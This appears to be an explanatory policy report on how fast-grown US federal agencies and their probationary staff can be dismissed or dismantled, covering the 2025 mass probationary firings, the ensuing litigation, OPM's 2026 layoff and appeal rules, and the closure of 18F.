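# Political reversal of fast-grown agencies and the exposure of recent hires

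## How a US agency and its staff can be undone

A US agency can be undone in several ways when opponents of the party or coalition that created it take power. These range from dismissing recent hires to repealing the law that established the agency, and they differ in who can use them, how fast they work and who can object. Agencies that have grown quickly are more vulnerable to dismissals because many of their staff have not yet served long enough to earn the usual job protections.

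Researchers with longer runs of data have disputed Herbert Kaufman's 1976 argument that American agencies are essentially immortal, as Libgober (2023) recounts. In early 2025, the General Services Administration, which handles property and purchasing for the rest of the government, closed a technology office called 18F overnight. Its roughly 90 staff learned of this from an email sent at 1am on a Saturday, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F*. In the same period, agencies dismissed about 25,000 recently hired or promoted employees. A judge later ruled those dismissals unlawful but did not order agencies to rehire anyone, according to Government Executive's *Trump's mass probationary firings were illegal, judge concludes* (2025).

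Kaufman counted organisations, whereas the 25,000 were employees, and most of the agencies they worked for still exist. 18F was an organisation, but it was not created by statute.

### Statutory agencies and administrative offices

The executive branch may not eliminate an agency that Congress established by statute or ignore the duties the statute imposes, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025). Many offices inside agencies have a weaker legal basis because a department head created them, using a "housekeeping" statute that lets heads regulate the running of their own departments and a power to delegate work to subordinates. The Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare created an Office of Human Development Services this way in 1977, and the Comptroller General, who audits the government for Congress, found that the Secretary had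 the authority to do so.

A later head can usually use the same discretion to merge, move or close such an office without asking Congress, unless an appropriation or another statute prevents it.

Congress and the president share control over a statutory agency. Congress decides how much money the agency gets and what it is for. Officials may not spend more, and they generally may not transfer money meant for one body to another. The president appoints and supervises the agency's leaders. For decades the law barred presidents from dismissing members of many regulatory commissions without cause, but on June 29, 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The president can probably now do the same to members of dozens of similar commissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter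 and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank. So a new president can quickly put a sympathetic person in charge of almost any agency, and that person then manages the staff within the limits of civil service law.

### Kinds of federal appointment

Those limits vary with the type of job. Most federal employees belong to the competitive service, where applicants compete on objective criteria and new hires in permanent posts normally serve a one-year probationary period. About a third belong to the excepted service, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Categories of Federal Civil Service Employment* (2026). The excepted service covers jobs for which ordinary competitive examination is impracticable, such as attorney positions, and some posts for recent graduates in science and engineering. Many excepted-service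 staff wait two years for full protection, or one year if they have veterans' preference.

The competitive service also has time-limited appointments. A temporary appointment lasts up to a year, and a term appointment lasts more than one year but fewer than four. An agency can shed employees on either kind by letting their appointments run out.

A probationary employee is in the first year or two of an appointment and has few procedural rights against dismissal. Some long-serving staff who have changed jobs are also probationary. Employees past this stage are much harder to remove. The agency must give them 30 days' written notice and a chance to answer. If they appeal, it must prove that the alleged conduct occurred, that it bears on the efficiency of the service, and that the penalty is reasonable.

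Even a long-serving employee can lose this protection if the job is reclassified. In June 2026 President Trump moved about 8,000 career positions into a new class called Schedule Policy/Career, for jobs that influence policy. Employees in such jobs do not have the ordinary notice and appeal rights. When agency heads chose which positions to propose, one factor they considered was whether the holder worked with proposed regulations, as many employees at any regulator do.

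### The channel for employment disputes

A federal employee who thinks a dismissal was unlawful must usually appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) before going to court. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 divided the old Civil Service Commission into the MSPB, which hears employees' appeals, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which makes personnel policy. An administrative judge at the MSPB takes the case first, and the three board members can then review it before it goes to the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit.

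Lawyers call this channelling. An analysis in Lawfare sets out the Supreme Court's test, from the case *Thunder Basin*. A judge asks whether Congress meant the special scheme to keep cases out of the ordinary trial courts, and whether the claim at hand is the type it meant the scheme to handle. If both answers are yes, even a constitutional claim has to go through the MSPB.

This arrangement depends on the MSPB, whose members the president appoints. In February 2025 Trump fired one of them, and the board soon lacked the quorum it needed to issue final decisions. Some judges began to doubt whether employees should still have to go through it. On May 26, 2026, the Supreme Court summarily reversed a lower court that had raised this doubt (Bloomberg Government, *Justices Side With Trump in Immigration Judges Venue Fight*, 2026).

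Since September 2, 2026, probationary employees and staff who lose their jobs in layoffs have also had more limited ways to appeal. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) itself now hears their new appeals, according to an OPM guide (2026). OPM's adjudicators decide mainly on written records, and its director can reopen a decision before it becomes final. Employees can no longer take the final decision to a federal court, according to Government Executive's *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals* (2026).

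OPM has two arguments for the change. The first is delay, since the MSPB resolved only 55.8 percent of its cases within 120 days in fiscal year 2025. That is a real problem, though the president helped cause it by firing a board member. The second, made in the Federal Register's *Reduction in Force Appeals* (2026), is that Congress never wrote a right to appeal layoffs into the civil service statute, so the right came from OPM's own regulations and OPM may move it. Raymond Limon, a former MSPB member, replies that the whole point of the 1978 Act was to give such cases to an independent body.

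Whoever is right about the law, in practice the MSPB still hears appeals from fully protected staff who are removed individually. But appeals against layoffs and probationary dismissals, the obvious tools against a young agency, now go to an office under the president's direction.

The government also says that Article II of the Constitution, which vests executive power in the president, lets it fire some employees regardless of civil service law, but the courts have not settled the question. In March 2026 the MSPB accepted this argument for immigration judges and dismissed their appeals (MSPB, *Case Report*, 2026). The full Federal Circuit has agreed to review that decision (Bloomberg Government, *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing*, 2026). In October Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, ruled that "Article II" firings violate both the separation of powers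 and civil service law (Wagner, *Judge*, 2026).

### Four routes of reversal

Dismissing probationary employees takes the least legal authority. An agency's own leadership can do it, and because the 30-day notice rule does not cover these staff, a dismissal can take effect almost at once. (In the case of the 25,000, the judge objected that OPM had given the order, when Congress had left the decision to each agency.) OPM's *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals* gives employees 30 days to appeal, on only a few grounds: that the agency acted for partisan political reasons or because of marital status, or that it skipped required steps when dismissing someone over something that predated the appointment. The employee carries the burden of proof and gets no discovery, so cannot demand documents from the agency. Recruits to the excepted service, apart from certain veterans, cannot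 use even this appeal.

Unions, states and nonprofit groups have challenged mass dismissals as a whole, with mixed results. A court in Washington, DC held in March 2026 that nonprofits' claims over mass firings had to go through the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), while other courts have let unions' challenges to large structural changes proceed, according to Tully Legal's *What Federal Employees Need to Know About Future Appeals*.

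Tenured staff can also be laid off through a reduction in force (RIF), the formal procedure for dismissing federal employees, regardless of their conduct, because the agency is abolishing jobs. The agency needs a reason from a fixed list, which includes lack of work, shortage of funds and reorganisation. It must generally give 60 days' written notice, or at least 30 with OPM's approval, under the rules that OPM's director summarised in *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force* (Kupor, 2026). Normally the agency ranks employees within a competitive area, the part of the agency whose staff compete for the remaining jobs. If it abolishes every job in that area within 180 days, it can skip the ranking because there are no remaining jobs to compete for.

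Almost any determined agency head can use this route, because reorganisation is an easy reason to give. It is slower than a probationary dismissal, though, and leaves more paperwork to challenge. An employee can argue on appeal that the agency broke the rules, and a union contract may provide a grievance procedure instead. Unions have also sued directly, and one suit over layoffs during the 2025 government shutdown ended in a settlement in principle, according to Law360's *Unions, Feds Reach Deal In Gov't Shutdown Layoffs Suit*.

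New leadership can also keep an agency's staff but withhold money or work. A single memo may be enough to stop the agency from awarding grants, opening investigations or writing rules. Some of this is clearly lawful, because presidents may set priorities and use discretion in enforcement. It becomes legally doubtful when officials refuse to spend money that Congress has appropriated for a purpose, or to perform a duty that a statute requires. This route therefore needs more authority than a layoff, though it can be quicker.

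In 1973 the Nixon administration tried to close the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency. Congress had told the agency to run its grant programmes until June 1975 and had funded them until June 1973. In January 1973 Nixon announced that he would request no money for the following year, and the agency's head told grantees to start winding down. A federal court stopped this, holding that a budget request could not override an existing instruction from Congress and that the plan to end the agency itself was unlawful. The people best placed to bring such a case are those who lose money or services, but they first have to show standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own that a court can remedy. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this difficulty may be why courts have rarely ruled on how far a president's reorganisation powers go.

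Only Congress can abolish a statutory agency outright, by passing a law that the president signs or by overriding a veto. Presidents could once abolish agencies through reorganisation plans, under authority that Congress delegated to them and that has since lapsed. They submitted more than 100 of these plans between 1932 and 1984, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority*, and one abolished the National Aeronautics and Space Council in 1973.

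Abolishing an agency by statute tends to be slow, because groups with a stake in it resist and someone has to decide where each of its functions will go. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, closed in stages between 1981 and 1985. Once Congress has acted, though, employees and clients have little basis for challenging the decision in court, since the Supreme Court has described Congress's control over the "existence of executive offices" as plenary. Congress can get much the same result by cutting the agency's budget to zero.

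### People, organisation and function

A reversal can remove an agency's staff, its organisation or its legal functions, and often one is lost while another survives. The U.S. Government Manual's *History of Agency Organizational Changes* (2020) records that when the Civil Aeronautics Board closed, most of its remaining functions passed to the Secretary of Transportation and the rest to the Postal Service. Such transfers complicate any count of abolished agencies. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reports that the political scientist David Lewis found that 251 of the 426 agencies established since 1946 no longer existed by 1997, but in many cases their functions had only been transferred elsewhere.

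By contrast, an agency is hollowed out when it loses most of its staff, money or activity while its legal basis and function remain in place. The leading recent example is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending. 18F lost its function along with its staff and money, because no statute required anyone to continue its work.

The president can reassign a function without going through Congress if the statute gives it to the president, but not if the statute gives it to a named agency. A department head can often reassign tasks within the department. When a function moves from one agency to another, employees who spend at least half their time on it generally have a right to move with it before any related layoff. Under the 2026 rules, that right does not apply to moves within a single agency, so a department head could shift a regulator's duties to a different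 office and leave the regulator's staff behind.

The people are the hardest of the three to restore. A court can order an agency to resume a duty, and a later Congress can fund it again. The judge who ruled against the 2025 dismissals said that the Supreme Court had already rejected reinstatement in the case and that many of those dismissed "would no longer be willing or able to return to their posts."

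## Probationary status and the mass dismissals of 2025

Probation largely determines how many of an agency's staff new leadership can remove within days. Congress requires probation in the competitive service but leaves its length to regulation, and OPM set the usual period of one year, according to *Federal Workforce* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In the excepted service, the equivalent is called a trial period. A few agencies have had authority to set longer periods, including the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Departments of Homeland Security and Defense, according to MSPB's *Improving Federal Leadership Through Better Probationary Practices*.

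Until April 2025, an agency that dismissed a probationary employee for poor work only had to state in writing its conclusions about the person's shortcomings and the date the dismissal took effect. The grounds for appeal were already about as narrow as they are now. Probationary employees can still take complaints of racial or sex discrimination to a separate body, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

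Long-serving staff who change jobs can become probationary because appeal rights depend on current continuous service, not total years in government. In the excepted service, according to MSPB, only time "in the same or similar positions" counts. An engineer with ten years of federal service who takes a policy job in the excepted service can therefore start again from zero. Someone who moves between similar jobs without a break may keep full rights, even if the new agency's records list them as probationary.

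Promotion can have a similar effect. An employee who becomes a supervisor for the first time serves a probationary period in that role. Someone who fails it normally returns to a job at the old grade rather than leaving the government, but federal workforce data do not distinguish probationary supervisors from new hires.

### The case for probation

OPM's *Practical Tips for Supervisors of Probationers* calls probation "the final stage of the hiring process". A manager who has watched someone work for a year knows things no application could show, and can correct a hiring mistake far more easily before the employee gains full protection than after.

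Administrations of both parties have complained that managers make poor use of the probationary period. Partnership for Public Service's *Using the probationary period for skills-based hiring* describes supervisors who let the deadline pass, so that new staff gain permanent status "on autopilot". In December 2023, under President Biden, OPM advised agencies to remind supervisors four months before each period ended and again one month before. Federal News Network's *OPM tees up more changes for probationary federal employees* (2025) reports that the Trump administration's OPM later cited a 2005 MSPB study and a 2015 GAO report to support the same complaint.

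This is a good argument for reviewing each new employee properly, but not for dismissing people because they happen to be on probation on a particular date.

### February 2025

On January 20, 2025, the day Trump took office, OPM's acting director, Charles Ezell, sent agencies a memo telling them to give OPM a list of all their probationary employees by January 24 and to decide promptly whether to keep them. He noted that agencies could dismiss such employees "without triggering appeal rights to the Merit Systems Protection Board", as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) recorded in its findings of fact. He also reminded agencies that they could put staff on paid leave or move them to other duties for up to 120 days.

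The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), which Judge William Alsup based on OPM's emails. As often as once a day, OPM asked agencies for updated lists of the employees they had dismissed and those they planned to keep. It also required agencies to explain why they wanted to keep anyone.

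On February 12 OPM told agencies to act by the end of the next day. On February 14 it extended the deadline to February 17 and said it had asked them to dismiss every probationary employee they had not identified as "mission-critical". Staff lower in the agencies understood this as an order. The Forest Service told supervisors in a briefing paper that OPM had directed all agencies to dismiss everyone who had not completed probation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted the paper in March.

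OPM also supplied a template letter with blanks for the employee's name, job title and agency. The prewritten reason for dismissal was that, based on performance, the employee had not shown that "further employment at the Agency would be in the public interest". OPM told agencies that each letter had to identify a deficiency in performance or conduct, but that no earlier evaluation needed to have mentioned it.

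Agencies that wanted to keep their probationary employees had to ask the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) to exempt them. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, had 20 probationary employees among its 435 staff. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote on January 24 that the board had decided to keep all 20. She wrote again on February 5, explaining that 13 of them were working on the recent midair collision in Washington and others on a crash in Philadelphia and a bridge collapse in Baltimore. Noah Peters, an adviser at OPM, then agreed that it was "fine to exempt them".

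The Department of Justice had 10,468 probationary employees and kept all of them. OPM first exempted four of the department's legal offices, and at some point extended the exemption to all its probationary attorneys. According to a departmental email, this was because the White House relied on these lawyers to carry out the president's executive orders and defend them in court. So an agency's chances of keeping its recent hires depended partly on how useful its staff were to the new administration, and a regulator that the administration opposed was likely to be treated much less favorably.

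Agencies dismissed 25,406 probationary employees in less than a month. Federal Worker Rights' *Responding to OPM director Scott Kupor on probationary employee terminations* (2025), written by a lawyer who represents federal staff, reports 3,200 dismissals in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and 1,700 in the Interior Department. It says those dismissed included professionals who had recently come from the private sector and long-serving federal employees who had changed jobs. The IRS did not correctly identify all its mission-critical staff when it decided whom to exempt. After its Human Capital Office sent the dismissal notices, the IRS tried to rehire a small number of people it had wrongly selected, according to *IRS Terminated Probationary Employees Without Following Internal Procedures and Considering Individual Performance*.

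### The March injunction and the Supreme Court's stay

The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), a union, sued OPM on February 19 alongside other unions and nonprofit groups (*AFGE v. OPM*). Judge Alsup issued a temporary order against the directive, and on March 4 OPM reissued its January memo with an added statement that agencies had the final decision.

On March 13 Alsup ordered the departments of Veterans Affairs, Agriculture, Defense, Energy, Interior and Treasury to reinstate their dismissed probationary staff. His order rested on claims by nine nonprofit groups that the dismissals would deprive their members of public services. Veterans' organisations, for example, cited delays in getting prosthetic limbs. On April 8 the Supreme Court suspended the order because these allegations were not enough to give the groups standing, according to the Congressional Research Service's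 *OPM v. AFGE and Related Litigation* (2025). The Court did not rule on whether the dismissals were lawful. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson dissented.

In a parallel case in Maryland, nineteen states and the District of Columbia argued that the dismissals were really a layoff, which would have entitled the states to advance notice. Judge James Bredar agreed and ordered 18 agencies to reinstate staff. An appeals court suspended his order on April 9, and in September it held that the states lacked standing.

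So the higher courts removed the remedy without deciding the main question. By the time Alsup decided it on September 12, seven months had passed.

### Why the court rejected the government's defence

The government argued that OPM had only given guidance and that each agency had made its own decision. The distinction mattered because Congress gives each agency head the power to hire and fire that agency's staff. OPM's director has that power only over OPM's own employees. The director can order another agency to dismiss someone only when an investigation finds that person unsuitable for federal employment, and nobody claimed that OPM had made such a finding.

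Government lawyers compared the February emails to OPM's advice of December 2023. Alsup replied that the earlier advice had set no deadline for dismissals and had not required agencies to seek exemptions or use a letter with the reason already written.

The lawyers also cited the Justice Department as proof that agencies could choose to keep everyone. This is the government's best evidence, and OPM did leave some matters to agencies, such as whether to spare disabled veterans. But the Justice Department had asked OPM for its exemption. The accident investigators' experience is also very hard to reconcile with the government's account, because Homendy's first email would have been enough if agencies had been free to decide.

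The government's lawyers also quoted Peters as telling agencies they could exempt whomever they wanted from "the President's directive to dramatically reduce the size of the federal workforce". Alsup found that Peters had never written the part about the President's directive. The lawyers had attached it to a narrower remark about a list of suggested exemptions.

Alsup held that OPM had exceeded its powers. He also found the directive arbitrary because it required agencies to cite poor performance when nobody had considered the employees' performance.

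Judge Alsup declined to order reinstatement because of the Supreme Court's emergency orders and because reorganisations had eliminated many of the posts. He barred OPM from ordering dismissals at other agencies, and told most of the agencies in the case to correct their personnel files and write to each dismissed employee by November 14. The letters had to say that the dismissal was not based on the employee's personal performance. In letters sent under an earlier version of the order, agencies had added that they disagreed with the judge, so this time he prohibited such comments.

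The judge also left agencies free to dismiss anyone, provided they made the decision themselves, did not use the template and followed other applicable law. The ruling therefore gives a young agency some protection from OPM but almost none from its own new head.

The government appealed within days (Mealey's, *Government Appeals Partial Summary Judgment In En Masse Worker Firing Case*, 2025). It has since urged the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reverse Alsup's ruling, arguing that OPM acted within its authority, that Alsup lacked jurisdiction and that the workers are "simply out of luck" (Law360, *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*). In June 2026, GAO described the appeal as ongoing. At an earlier hearing on one of the preliminary orders, Ninth Circuit judges had asked whether the unions should have sued the individual agencies instead of OPM (Bloomberg Law,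 *9th Cir. Skeptical of Union View on Trump Federal Worker Firings*).

### Complaints outside the courts

Some dismissed employees went to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates unlawful personnel practices and can take cases to the MSPB. At first this worked. On March 5, 2025, the MSPB ordered the Agriculture Department to temporarily reinstate about 6,000 people, according to an Economic Policy Institute timeline. But Trump replaced the special counsel, and the office reversed its position. In a brief that May, it told the MSPB that the dismissals were lawful and called OPM's encouragement of wider use of probation "a welcome development". In August 2026, a judge dismissed a suit by two former employees who wanted the office to reopen its investigations (HCAMag's *Judge dismisses fired federal employees' push to reopen termination investigations*).

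Others have brought class actions at the MSPB. They argue that the dismissals were in effect a reduction in force, so the agencies owed them the protections of a layoff. An MSPB judge rejected this argument in the Homeland Security case. She reasoned that the board could not hear claims that the department had broken the rules for a reduction in force, because the department had not followed the procedures for one.

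In July 2026, two lawyers for dismissed Homeland Security and Interior employees challenged this result at the Federal Circuit in *Brief of Petitioners* (Scott-Railton and Bennett, 2026). They argued that the government was using its own failure to comply with the law to prevent anyone from suing, according to *Fired DHS, Interior probationary workers challenge MSPB ruling* (Doubleday, 2026). The objection seems right to me as a matter of fairness, but the court still has to find a basis for it in the statute.

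 On the MSPB judge's reasoning, an agency that ignores the layoff rules entirely is safer than one that applies them badly.

### Changes to the rules since April 2025

On April 24, 2025, Trump issued an executive order that reversed the default for probationary employees. Previously, they became permanent unless the agency dismissed them. Now their employment ends unless the agency certifies, in the last 30 days of the period, that keeping them would advance the public interest, and the employee has to make the case for staying. This addresses the complaint about permanent status "on autopilot", but it also lets a new agency head remove recruits by not signing the certification. OPM's *Supplemental Guidance on Probationary Trial Periods* (2025) includes a sample petition for reinstating an employee, presumably for cases where a manager missed the deadline by accident.

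The order also widened the permissible reasons for dismissal. Agencies may consider their own needs and interests, and whether the person's employment would advance the goals of the agency or the government. They no longer have to tell dismissed employees what was wrong with their work.

These changes would make a repeat of the February 2025 dismissals much harder to challenge. Alsup objected that OPM had given the order and that the letters gave a false reason. An agency head who made the decision alone and wrote that the recruits did not advance the agency's new goals would probably avoid both objections.

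The order also cancelled the old appeal procedures, according to OPM's December 2025 proposal to replace them. OPM held that probationary employees had no right to appeal until it issued a final rule. It published that rule on August 3, 2026, and applied it only to dismissals from September 2 onwards. In OPM's view, people dismissed in the 16 months between the order and that date had no appeal of this kind. If an employee wins under the new system, OPM can order reinstatement and back pay.

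A later president could repeal the executive order, as the Congressional Research Service points out, whereas a statute would last longer. One bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would set probation at one year for new employees and six months for those who move or are promoted.

### The exposed share

The exposed share is the fraction of an agency's staff who are still probationary on a given date. It depends on how fast the agency has grown, how quickly people leave and how long probation lasts.

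Suppose that staff numbers grow at a steady rate g per year, that people leave at rate a, and that probation lasts P years. To grow at g while losing staff at a, the agency must hire at a rate of g + a times its current size. If it has N staff today, it had N·e^(−gs) staff s years ago, so it was then hiring (g + a)·N·e^(−gs) people a year. Of those recruits, a fraction e^(−as) remain. Adding up the remaining recruits from the last P years and dividing by N gives:

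exposed share = 1 − e^(−(g + a)P)

| Agency | g | a | One-year probation | Two-year probation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0 | 0.06 | 6% | 11% |
| Doubling every two years | 0.35 | 0.10 | 36% | 59% |
| Doubling every year | 0.69 | 0.10 | 55% | 80% |

The formula assumes that growth has been steady for at least P years, that new and experienced staff are equally likely to leave, and that every recruit starts a new probationary period. Under these assumptions, the share would be 100 percent in an agency younger than P years. The true share is lower when recruits leave sooner than their colleagues, as they often do, or when the agency hires experienced staff who keep their appeal rights, but promotions to supervisor raise it.

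Exposure falls once growth stops, but how quickly depends on the length of probation, P. If the agency that doubles every year stays the same size for the year before a change of government, the exposed share drops from 55 percent to about 10 percent with one-year probation. With two-year probation, it is still about 59 percent.

At the end of 2024, the 11 agencies GAO studied had about 1.88 million employees, of whom about 333,000, or 18 percent, appeared in the data as probationary. That is three times the share the formula gives for a stable agency with one-year probation. Most of the difference probably comes from GAO's definition, which includes people on "conditional" appointments, a status that normally lasts three years. With P = 3, the formula gives 16 percent. The actual share ranged from 5 percent at the Federal Aviation Administration to 32 percent at the Veterans Benefits Administration.

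### How many people left and how many returned

The share of staff on probation limits how many people a government can dismiss by this route, and in 2025 the administration dismissed only some of them. The Agriculture Department dismissed 6,000 people, or about 30 percent of its probationary staff by GAO's broad count. By the same count, HHS dismissed about 19 percent, and Homeland Security dismissed 313 people, or about 1 percent.

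Over the whole year, 19 percent of probationary employees left the 11 agencies, compared with 15 percent of all employees. At the Energy Department the figures were 34 and 19 percent, while at Interior probationary staff left at a lower rate than their colleagues. GAO counted 41,482 voluntary departures by probationary staff and 9,403 involuntary ones. The voluntary category includes people who took the administration's deferred resignation offer, which put them on paid leave before they left. Federal Worker Rights' *DOGE's war on the federal workforce by the numbers* (2025) objects that many of them resigned because the administration was threatening to dismiss those who stayed.

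Many of the people dismissed in February got their jobs back. Federal Worker Rights' *MSPB update* estimates that lawsuits saved about 17,000 jobs, the difference between about 24,000 dismissal notices and OPM's figure of just under 7,000 final dismissals. The reinstatement orders were in force for less than a month, but most agencies did not dismiss people again when the orders lapsed. The employees' lawyers think this is because OPM had devised the policy hastily and it had little political support. Agencies that were losing thousands of people to resignations may also have seen less need for dismissals.

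The estimate is rough. OPM's figure looks low beside the 9,403 involuntary departures GAO counted at only 11 agencies, although GAO's count also includes layoffs and expired appointments. Some agencies put reinstated staff on paid leave instead of returning them to work. HHS dismissed at least 1,600 of its reinstated staff again in May 2025. The Commerce Department also dismissed many a second time, then took back about 50 who had completed their probation between the two dismissals.

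Alsup assumed that those who did not return had "moved on with their lives and found new jobs". A survey of dismissed employees suggests that this was too optimistic. Federal News Network's *Many fired probationary employees have not ‘moved on,’ survey shows* (2026) reports that among respondents who had found new work, 68 percent earned less than before, and the most common answer to a question about job searches was more than 100 applications. 27unihted's *The Probationary Project Pt 2* reports that many respondents had worked at their agency for several years before the dismissal. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, so these percentages may not hold for everyone dismissed, but they suggest that some former staff would have accepted reinstatement even after seven months.

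### Recruitment after the dismissals

Federal agencies hired about 127,000 people in 2025 while nearly 378,000 left, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). The number of probationary employees at the 11 agencies in a separate GAO study fell by 30 percent during the year, to about 232,000. At the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, it fell by about half, from 2,609 to 1,274.

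By May 2026 OPM was trying to recruit again. Its director, Scott Kupor, said in an interview that it was "an amazing time to be in public service," according to WTOP's *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (2026). The dismissals may have discouraged applicants, particularly specialists who would have to give up secure jobs elsewhere. But the hiring figures cannot establish this, because the administration froze recruitment for most federal positions during 2025, which would have reduced hiring regardless of how many people applied.

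## Layoff order and the closure of 18F

Until September 2026, the most recently hired employees were usually laid off first in a reduction in force (RIF). Since 1944 Congress has required the layoff rules to give "due effect" to tenure, veterans' preference, length of service and performance ratings, but it has left the weight of each factor to regulation. OPM's *Reduction in Force* (2026), which proposed replacing the regulations, explains that for decades they put seniority well ahead of performance. Those rules still applied when the General Services Administration (GSA) closed 18F.

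### The ranking before September 2026

An agency planning a RIF first defined the competitive area. Within that area, it grouped jobs with the same grade, type of work and duties into "competitive levels". It then ranked the people at each level on a "retention register" and released those at the bottom first.

Tenure came first in the ranking. Group I held permanent employees who had finished probation and typically had more than three years of service. Group II held permanent employees with less service, including those still on probation, and group III held people on term and similar appointments. Everyone in group I ranked above everyone in group II, regardless of performance ratings.

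Within each group, veterans with a service-connected disability rated at 30 percent or more ranked highest for retention, followed by other eligible veterans and then everyone else. The agency ranked employees within each of these categories by length of service, adding extra years for performance. An Outstanding rating was worth 20 years, the level below it 16 and Fully Successful 12, and the agency added the average of an employee's last three ratings.

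Suppose five analysts do the same job in the competitive service, and ratings run from 1 to 5. One of them, Evans, is still on probation and has no rating yet, so the agency assigns its most common rating, 3.

| Employee | Years of service | Eligible veteran | Ratings | Tenure group | Years with performance credit | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | 6 | Yes | 3, 3, 3 | I | 18 | 1 |
| Chen | 15 | No | 3, 3, 3 | I | 27 | 2 |
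| Adams | 5 | No | 5, 5, 5 | I | 25 | 3 |
| Diaz | 2 | No | 5, 5 | II | 22 | 4 |
| Evans | Under 1 | No | None | II | About 13 | 5 |

If the agency abolishes two of the five jobs, it lays off Evans and Diaz. Diaz has excellent ratings and more credited years than Baker, but neither matters because Diaz is in group II. Baker outranks Chen only because of veterans' preference.

Recent hires could also lose their jobs when the agency abolished someone else's. Under "bump and retreat" rights, an employee released from one level could sometimes displace a colleague with lower standing at another level. Abolishing one senior post could therefore force out a junior employee in a different type of job.

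### The change from seniority to performance

OPM left the ranking unchanged in 2025. It proposed new rules in March 2026 and published the final version on August 3. The final OPM rule applies to layoff notices issued from September 2, 2026, and requires agencies that sent notices earlier to finish those layoffs under the old rules.

Performance now comes first in the layoff order. Each of an employee's last three ratings within four years earns points: 7 for Level 5, 5 for Level 4, 3 for Level 3 and none for anything lower. Veterans get 3 extra points, or 5 if they have a disability rated at 30 percent or more. Tenure and length of service only break ties. Kupor explains in a memo to agencies that staff in the competitive and excepted services are on separate registers and that probationary employees are not ranked.

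In the example, Adams and Diaz each have 21 points, with Diaz's missing third rating filled by the average of the other two. Adams ranks higher because tenure breaks the tie. Baker has 12 points and Chen has 9. The agency can choose whether to keep Evans. If it abolishes two jobs, it releases Chen and Evans, or Chen and Baker if it keeps Evans. Chen, who has 15 years of service, leaves in both cases, and Diaz stays.

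This partly helps young agencies, because recruits who have finished probation and earned high ratings can now outrank colleagues with far more service. In *OPM's proposed reduction in force rule*, the Partnership for Public Service welcomes the greater weight on ratings because it expects agencies that keep their best performers to serve the public better. But it questions how the change will work alongside OPM's other changes to performance management and appeals.

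That concern is serious, because supervisors write the ratings and a new administration chooses who leads the supervisors. Recent hires are especially vulnerable to a biased rating. If an employee has only one rating, the agency triples its points, so the person can have 21 points or 9 depending on a single review. Under the old rules, a poor rating did less damage because it could not move anyone out of a tenure group.

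A coalition of unions and civil society groups objected more broadly, in comments that Democracy Forward published, that Congress required objective layoff procedures to limit favouritism and pretext. Length of service is hard to manipulate, but it also protects weak performers. OPM's main precedent is the Defense Department, which Congress told in 2015 to base layoffs primarily on performance. Congress dropped that requirement in 2021, but the department kept the system because it believes it helps maintain a high-performing workforce. This is some evidence that managers find the system workable, but it does not show how a hostile leadership might use it.

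OPM has also capped high ratings at 40 percent of employees, according to Federal News Network's *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees* (2026). If "high" means the top two levels and the same people earn them every year, as many as 60 percent of staff could have three Level 3 ratings, which would give each of them 9 points. Tenure and length of service would still decide the order among those without veterans' points.

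The new treatment of probationary employees gives managers more freedom. Leaving these employees out of the ranking could help them, as OPM argues, because an agency may now keep a promising recruit while releasing a permanent employee. It also lets a new agency head keep favoured recruits and remove the others without comparing them to anyone. Probationary employees dismissed in a layoff get a modified written notice explaining that the agency did not rank them. If the agency instead decides that keeping them is not in the public interest, it does not have to send a layoff notice.

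OPM wanted simpler rules partly because the old ones were slow and easy to get wrong. It quotes a former federal employee who called them "the ultimate bureaucratic poison pill". Their complexity gave staff some protection because it made layoffs unattractive to managers. By OPM's count, more than 92.5 percent of departures in 2025 were voluntary, including early retirements and the deferred resignation programme, and a very small share came from RIFs. The resignation offers may have done more than the complexity to keep RIFs rare, but either way few agencies had to use the ranking on a large scale.

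### When an agency abolishes the whole competitive area

Rank protects people only if some jobs remain. If the five analysts are the only staff in their competitive area and the agency abolishes all five posts, Baker and Chen lose their jobs along with Evans. How the area is defined can therefore matter more than anyone's service or ratings.

Under the old rules, the smallest permissible area was a subdivision "under separate administration" within a local commuting area. OPM found the phrase vague and replaced it. An area can now be any unit or combination of units on the agency's official organisation chart, if its work, staff and supervision are clearly distinct. It can also be a geographic location. Agencies may not draw boundaries to target particular employees, and they need OPM's approval to create or materially change an area within 90 days before sending notices.

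These limits leave a new administration considerable room. An agency head who reorganises in the first month and sends layoff notices in the fifth does not need OPM's approval for the boundaries. If the reorganisation comes later, OPM must approve them, but the president appoints OPM's director.

An agency closing a whole area under the "liquidation" provision can now release people in any order. Previously, it had to follow a set order, although this affected only who left first.

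### 18F's history and finances

18F took its name from GSA's headquarters at 1800 F Street in Washington. The Obama administration launched it in March 2014 with a group of Presidential Innovation Fellows, technologists the White House had brought into government. They worked as consultants, helping other agencies build or buy software. By its tenth anniversary, 18F had completed 455 projects, according to Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office*.

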